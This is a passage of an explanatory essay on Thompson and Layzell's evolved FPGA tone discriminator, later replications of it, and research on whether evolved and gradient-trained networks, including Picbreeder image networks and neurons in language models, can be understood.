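They started by treating the chip as if it behaved digitally, with every working cell an ordinary logic gate, so that they could draw the circuit as a logic diagram. The diagram fell into three parts, which they called A, B and C. Parts A and B contained loops, in which a gate's output eventually returns to its own input. In many of the gates, a single input can determine the output. An AND gate with one input at 0, for example, outputs 0 whatever its other input is. They found that whenever the circuit's main input is high, a chain of such gates breaks every loop in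 A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in these two parts settle at fixed values and stay there until the input falls.

Part C produces the output. It contains a switch that can feed its output back to itself after about 9 nanoseconds. While A and B are at rest, this loop normally holds its value, so it works as a one-bit memory.

Thompson and Layzell then replaced the continuous tones with single pulses, in which the input goes high once and then falls. The circuit classified these correctly too, though the search had never tested it on them. The output went high after a 50-microsecond pulse and low after a 500-microsecond pulse. It changed only after the pulse had ended and reached its new value within 200 nanoseconds. The length of the gaps between pulses made no difference.

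The circuit therefore measures how long its input stays high. But according to the logic diagram, its gates stop changing 20 nanoseconds after the pulse begins, and a 50-microsecond pulse lasts 2,500 times as long. The diagram doesn't explain how the circuit's response could depend on the pulse's length.

The obvious suspicion was that the logic diagram was wrong and something was still moving around the loops. Thompson and Layzell looked for such activity in several ways:

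- They measured the chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages change. It fell to its resting level during the pulse.
- They connected internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes upset the circuit, but they managed to observe at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked. None of them changed during a pulse.
- They built a detector out of two spare cells to catch glitches too brief to see from outside. It found none in any of the loops.

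They also simulated the circuit on a computer. The simulated circuit came to rest within a few tens of nanoseconds, as the real one did, but it could not tell the pulses apart, even when they varied the delays and stray capacitances over wide ranges. They then built the circuit from separate small chips with similar relative delays, and this version also failed. The original chip stored the length of the pulse in some physical property that neither copy had.

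The best clue came from the circuit's ancestors. Thompson and Layzell went back through the run to the first variant that responded to frequency at all. Its output was steady during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two frequencies depending on how long the pulse had lasted. The variant's immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two had identical logic diagrams, and the mutations between them had changed only details that should make no difference, such as where a cell gets an input that it doesn't use. In a purely digital simulation, those mutations would have had no effect, so selection could not have favoured them.

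Part A of the final circuit still behaves in a similar way. When the pulse ends, A begins to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation differ after long and short pulses. Parts B and C turn this brief difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell could reproduce this second stage in simulation, so they understood it well.

It also explained the unconnected cells. The second stage depends on exactly how long signals take to travel from A to B and C, and all the unconnected cells lie on or right next to those signals' paths. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the cells, so the cells seem to fine-tune the delays. This is less mysterious than the usual account, in which parts communicate without wires, but it doesn't explain how clamping a cell physically changes the delay.

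The first stage, in which A starts differently after a long pulse, remained unexplained. Thompson and Layzell ruled out activity in the gates, heat from the circuit's own operation, and metastability, in which a gate hovers for a while between 0 and 1. They guessed that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but could not confirm this.

Thompson and Layzell nevertheless concluded that the circuit was very unlikely to run normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, as some systems with feedback do. The search scores could not have revealed such a fault, because each test lasted only five seconds. But in this circuit, every high half of the input wave breaks the feedback loops and returns the gates to a stable state. At 1 kHz, this happens a thousand times a second, so a disturbance in the loops has no time to build up. The argument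 doesn't cover ageing or changes in temperature, which could affect the delays or the unknown first stage.

### Repeating the experiment

Few people could follow up this work directly, because Xilinx soon stopped making the chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, explain that the XC6200 series, unusually, had a published format for its configuration bits. Later manufacturers kept their formats secret, so researchers no longer knew what a mutation would do. Others blame slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits, but Whitley and colleagues think the loss of the chip mattered more and that the approach never reached a dead end.

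*Evolution in Materio* (2006) describes a loosely similar experiment that used a physical material instead of the chip, with tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. The score was the percentage of measurements in which the output was on the correct side of 0.1 volts. Not all attempts succeeded, but one produced a working discriminator, so a score based on a threshold can work in some systems, although it had failed in Thompson's.

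Work on FPGAs became possible again after outsiders decoded the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley and colleagues used it to evolve an oscillator that had to produce a set number of pulses per second. They loaded the best result onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency enormously until the output stopped, but it recovered when the chip cooled. This circuit was much more fragile than Thompson's, at least when moved to another chip.

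Some of that comes from the chips themselves. Whitley and colleagues also designed a simple oscillator by hand and ran it on four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a difference of nearly 6% between supposedly identical devices.

Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, replicated the tone experiment by adapting Thompson's set-up to the iCE40 and evolving a working tone discriminator. So the original result was not peculiar to the Xilinx chip or to a single lucky run. But a circuit on such a different chip may not measure pulses in the same way, so the replication alone doesn't identify the unknown mechanism in Thompson's circuit.

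Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds to load each variant. At that speed, loading as many variants as Thompson tested would take ten days. Fritzsch and colleagues removed this obstacle with a chip they could reconfigure more than 130 times as often as earlier approaches allowed.

Whitley continued this work in a dissertation, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry* (2024). Anyone with an iCE40 and a small microcontroller can now run searches of this kind using free software called *BitstreamEvolution*. Its built-in scores count pulses or measure how much the output voltage varies, so anyone repeating Thompson's experiment would still have to write a score for telling the tones apart.

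## How far evolved classifiers can be understood

Grey said that nobody can understand the winning classifier. Whether that is true depends on what "understand" means, and here it can mean at least four things: knowing every weight or instruction, dividing the classifier into parts and saying what each part does, predicting its answers to new inputs, or knowing why the search arrived at this classifier and not another.

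Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. We have all four for the threshold unit with weights (1, −1). It outputs "bee" when a picture has more yellow than white, and we can trace its ancestry one mutation at a time. Thompson knew all 1,800 bits of the circuit that tells two tones apart and could predict its output at most frequencies, but nobody has explained how it measures a pulse.

The first kind of knowledge, of every weight or instruction, is available for any classifier that runs on a computer, because the computer needs them all to run it. This is true of both short rules and networks with billions of weights. People who say nobody understands these systems usually mean nobody can explain their parts, and sometimes that nobody can predict their behaviour.

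### Reading an evolved program

Programs and rules are the easiest case, since each instruction has a definition that anyone can look up. But evolution rarely finds the shortest version. Suppose a search on the six pictures described by yellow, striped and winged returned this tree:

[NOT ((NOT yellow) OR ((NOT striped) AND (NOT winged)))] OR [yellow AND (striped AND (NOT winged))]

It has 16 nodes. The first bracket is false if the picture isn't yellow, and also if it is neither striped nor winged, so it means the same as "yellow AND (striped OR winged)". The second bracket is true only for yellow, striped pictures without wings. The first bracket is already true for those, so the second never affects the answer. That leaves

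yellow AND (striped OR winged),

which has five nodes and is easy to apply by hand.

Both steps are valid for every possible input. With three features, a computer can confirm this by comparing the two versions on all eight combinations. With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so a simplifying program must use general rules of logic and may miss some of the code that does nothing.

A quicker method is to delete a piece of code and see whether any answer changes on the labelled examples. This can go wrong. Consider

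[yellow AND (striped OR winged)] OR [striped AND winged].

None of the six pictures is striped and winged but not yellow, so deleting the second bracket changes none of the six answers. It does change the classifier, because the longer version accepts any picture with at least two of the three features, even if it isn't yellow.

Both rules score 6 out of 6, so selection on accuracy favours neither, and two runs of the same search could easily return different ones. Someone who reads the shorter rule learns that this classifier requires yellow, not that all bees are yellow. The rules agree on seven of the eight possible inputs, and a labelled picture of the eighth kind would show which is right. One rule can be written in many ways, so it makes sense to test whether a search gives stable results by comparing the answers of several evolved rules rather than their text.

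Size can make a program unreadable in practice. Nobody could recover Langdon and Banzhaf's one-line polynomial by reading the bloated programs that evolved to fit it. Readability also depends on the features a program uses, because a reader can make sense of a rule about stripes and wings but probably not an equally short one about the brightness of pixels 217 and 340. People could recognise gradient descent in the training methods that AutoML-Zero evolved from elementary operations because they already knew the technique.

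### Two networks that draw the same skull

The individual weights of a neural network have no meanings to look up, so a network is much harder to divide into parts. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared evolved networks with gradient-trained ones that behave almost identically. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred pictures. They draw pictures instead of classifying them, but they consist of the same kinds of units and weights as classifiers.

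Each Picbreeder network draws a single picture. Its inputs are a point's coordinates, x and y, and the point's distance from the centre, √(x² + y²). Its outputs are the hue, saturation and brightness of that point. Running the network on every point produces the picture, which is therefore a complete record of what the network does. We can also colour every point according to the activity of one unit inside the network, which gives an image of everything that unit computes. We can't make such complete records for a classifier of photographs, because there are far too many possible photographs.

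Visitors to the site saw 15 pictures at a time and picked one or more as parents. A version of NEAT, which evolves wiring as well as weights, then produced the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could continue breeding from it.

Kumar and colleagues chose a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rearranged each evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers and kinds of unit, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. The copies look practically identical to the originals. (The rearrangement was necessary because gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train the skull network with its original wiring.)

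In the evolved skull network, the units' images become symmetric in the early layers and stay that way, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network has only 24 distinct unit images. In the gradient-trained copy, the units' images are irregular and patchy through all 12 inner layers, and only the final picture is symmetric.

Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept in several disconnected places, such as the left and right halves of a face. "Entangled" means that features that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent features have separate parts. They treat this as an ideal that the evolved networks approach.

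Two designs can compute the same function but respond differently when a weight changes. Suppose part of a network has to compute |x|, the distance of a point from the vertical midline. One design adds the outputs of two units, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), which handle the right and left sides separately. Another uses a single unit that computes |x| directly. Both designs give 2 at x = 2 and at x = −2. If we raise the weight on the first unit of the two-unit design from 1 to 1.5, the output becomes 3 at x = 2 but stays 2 at x = −2, so the function is no longer symmetric. The same change to the single unit's weight gives 3 at both points and preserves the symmetry.

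A weight sweep applies this test to a whole network. It varies one weight over a range, holds the others fixed, and redraws the picture each time. In the evolved skull, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the gradient-trained copies mostly produce meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues picked the printed examples to show both kinds of network at their best, and they published all the other sweeps.

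Kumar and colleagues tested whether the copies might be orderly in combinations of units rather than in single units. They redrew the skull copy's unit images along each layer's main directions of variation, and the result was only slightly tidier. They also made sweeps in random directions, which don't favour single units. These sweeps still changed the evolved skull in meaningful ways and still broke up the copy. Copies built only from units that compute max(z, 0), a standard choice, were fractured too.

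The contrast is clear, but the three pictures were hand-picked from nearly 10,000 that visitors published on the site. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joost Huizinga and others, which found that separately adjustable features were common in Picbreeder's networks, so the skull is probably not a fluke.

### What made the evolved networks orderly

The two skull networks differ in more than the search method, so comparing them doesn't establish that evolution makes more orderly networks than gradient descent. People chose the parents on Picbreeder, and people tend to like symmetric pictures. They were also free to follow whatever looked interesting, whereas gradient descent had the finished skull as its target from the first step. The evolved network also began small and grew.

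The skull's ancestry suggests that this history mattered. Symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and later changes built on it. It is harder for a network to learn the two halves separately and merge them later.

Kumar and colleagues therefore expect evolution towards a fixed target to produce disorder too. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards finished Picbreeder pictures. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the networks that originally produced the pictures. This is only indirect evidence, since a large network isn't necessarily disorderly.

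Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, trained networks with either a genetic algorithm or gradient descent on the same fixed task, learning the attributes of various plants and animals. They tracked how differently the hidden units responded to each category. With both methods, the networks separated plants from animals first and made finer distinctions, such as birds from fish, later.

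They then changed what selection rewarded. Each network got some gradient training before it was scored, but its offspring inherited the weights from before that training, so selection favoured networks that learned well. These networks separated all the levels at about the same time. In this case, changing the goal affected the order of learning more than replacing gradients with mutations did. The task is very small, though, and two networks can learn categories in the same order without being equally easy to understand.

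For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced the people who chose the parents with vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. They asked the models for pictures of familiar objects without naming one. One run produced a skull, and they varied individual weights in the network that drew it. The picture changed fairly smoothly and usually still looked like a skull, but no weight neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye.

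That result falls between those for the two earlier skulls, so human taste may not be essential. But it comes from a single network that draws a cruder skull, and the gradient-trained network it is compared with draws a different skull. A fairer test would train a network by gradient descent to draw the new skull. Earle and colleagues mention that the skulls differ and that NEAT grows its networks, while gradient descent trained a fixed design.

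The wiring alone has some effect on how orderly a network becomes. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network, replaced most of its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent. Some of the unit images became symmetric, but the network never became as orderly as the original.

They also started from a densely connected, gradient-trained network and repeatedly removed units whose images closely resembled those of other units in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left it noticeably more orderly. They then nudged each remaining weight, used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object, and scored the network by the share of weights for which it did. On the skull, butterfly and apple, the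 new method scored above zero, while three standard ways of removing weights scored zero despite leaving the same number. The score therefore depends on which connections remain as well as how many. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture.

The score is a rough measure, because a weight that does nothing also passes the test. Do and colleagues' theoretical explanation is also incomplete. It puts an upper limit on the share of orderly networks among those that fit, which can't show that orderly networks are common at the best depth. When Do and colleagues trained one network to draw all three pictures, the order disappeared. This result is more discouraging for classifiers, which have to deal with many kinds of picture.

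### Making gradient descent produce order

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept both gradient descent and the fixed target, but changed the loss. They trained a second network, an autoencoder, to squeeze the activity of the first network through a very narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The first network had to minimise

L = L_task + λ·L_aux,

where L_task is its error on the picture, L_aux is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and λ sets how much that error counts. Regular activity is easier to compress, so the extra term rewards it. In one version, the autoencoder had to reconstruct a unit's whole image, with 65,536 points, from two numbers and a label giving the unit's layer and type. It trained only on the points it already reconstructed best, because otherwise it might have adapted to the irregular activity it was supposed to discourage.

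With the extra term, gradient descent produced butterfly networks with much more regular and symmetric unit images. Sheppard and colleagues judged the regularity and symmetry by eye, and the results depended on the random starting weights. The networks also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. One network was regular but hardly "unified", because many of its units were nearly identical.

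They also tested whether regular activity helps a network generalise. A small transformer learned division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, from half of the 9,312 possible problems. Networks often memorise the training problems quickly but learn to solve the held-out ones only much later. With weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small, the median run took 98,000 steps to get 99% of the held-out problems right. Adding the best version of the new term cut the median to 8,000.

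Only part of this improvement comes from learning what order looks like. In another version, the trained autoencoder cut the number of transformer steps to 13,000, but an autoencoder with fixed random weights also cut it to 33,000. Limiting how the network's activity can vary therefore seems to help by itself. These numbers leave out the autoencoder's computation.

A small group did much of this work. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on both the original comparison and the autoencoder study, and Stanley helped create NEAT and Picbreeder. They have been fairly open about the limits of their evidence, but more independent replications would help.

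### How readable ordinary neurons are

Gradient-trained networks may also be easier to understand than the skull suggests. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most individual neurons (the units of a network) make sense if we look at them properly.

The best-known evidence against this came from a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers explained such neurons by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Cammarata once accepted this explanation but now thinks it was a misreading. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata says the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

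Cammarata blames the confusion in InceptionV1's later layers on flaws in its design and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. The claim is about a real classifier trained by gradient descent. If it holds up, the encoding can make a very large difference to readability.

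Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are treated separately. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that neurons have fairly simple descriptions and behave predictably. It also tested how many neurons a Qwen model needs at once. The model uses only some of its component networks for each token, and keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in those networks raised the loss by just 2.9%.

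The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) extended this test to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed grew about twentyfold, because the largest model has many more neurons. Explaining one of its answers therefore still requires following far more neurons, even if each one is readable.

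Other researchers are more sceptical. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata also calls it a working hypothesis. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings.

A network can have both readable neurons and fractured representations. One neuron might respond to a butterfly's left wing and another to its right wing. Both would be easy to label, but the network would still have no single part for wings. We therefore can't tell from the labels of individual neurons whether the network uses a general rule or many special cases.

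Behaviour alone also isn't enough to tell whether a model has learned a general method. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3, an early large language model, was right every time they asked it to add up some pencils, pens and erasers, but wrong every time they asked about chickens, ducks and geese, so it apparently had no general method for adding objects. GPT-4 got both right, but it may have learned either a general method or separate methods that covered more cases.

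### Search method, objective or encoding?

The encoding limits how readable a classifier can be. A short rule about named features is easy to follow, a list of weights needs much more analysis, and even a complete list of the bits on Thompson's chip didn't explain its behaviour. But a suitable encoding doesn't guarantee a readable classifier. The two skull networks had the same layers and kinds of unit, and a bloated program is harder to follow than a short one even though both use the same operations.

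For a given encoding, the objective and the path of the search seem to matter more than whether the search uses mutations or gradients. Gradient descent produced fairly orderly butterfly networks when the loss also rewarded regular activity, while NEAT produced needlessly large networks when it had a fixed target. This conclusion is tentative because most comparisons changed several things at once. A better experiment would use both mutations and gradients on networks that grow in the same way, with the same sequence of intermediate pictures as targets. If both methods produced orderly networks, the choice between them would hardly matter.

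Unlike the Picbreeder skull, most evolved classifiers come from a search that has a fixed set of labelled examples from the start and a score that rewards correct answers but not orderly parts. There is no good reason to expect them to be easier to understand than gradient-trained classifiers with the same encoding. For anyone who needs a readable classifier, a better approach is to start with an encoding that people can read and include simplicity in the score.
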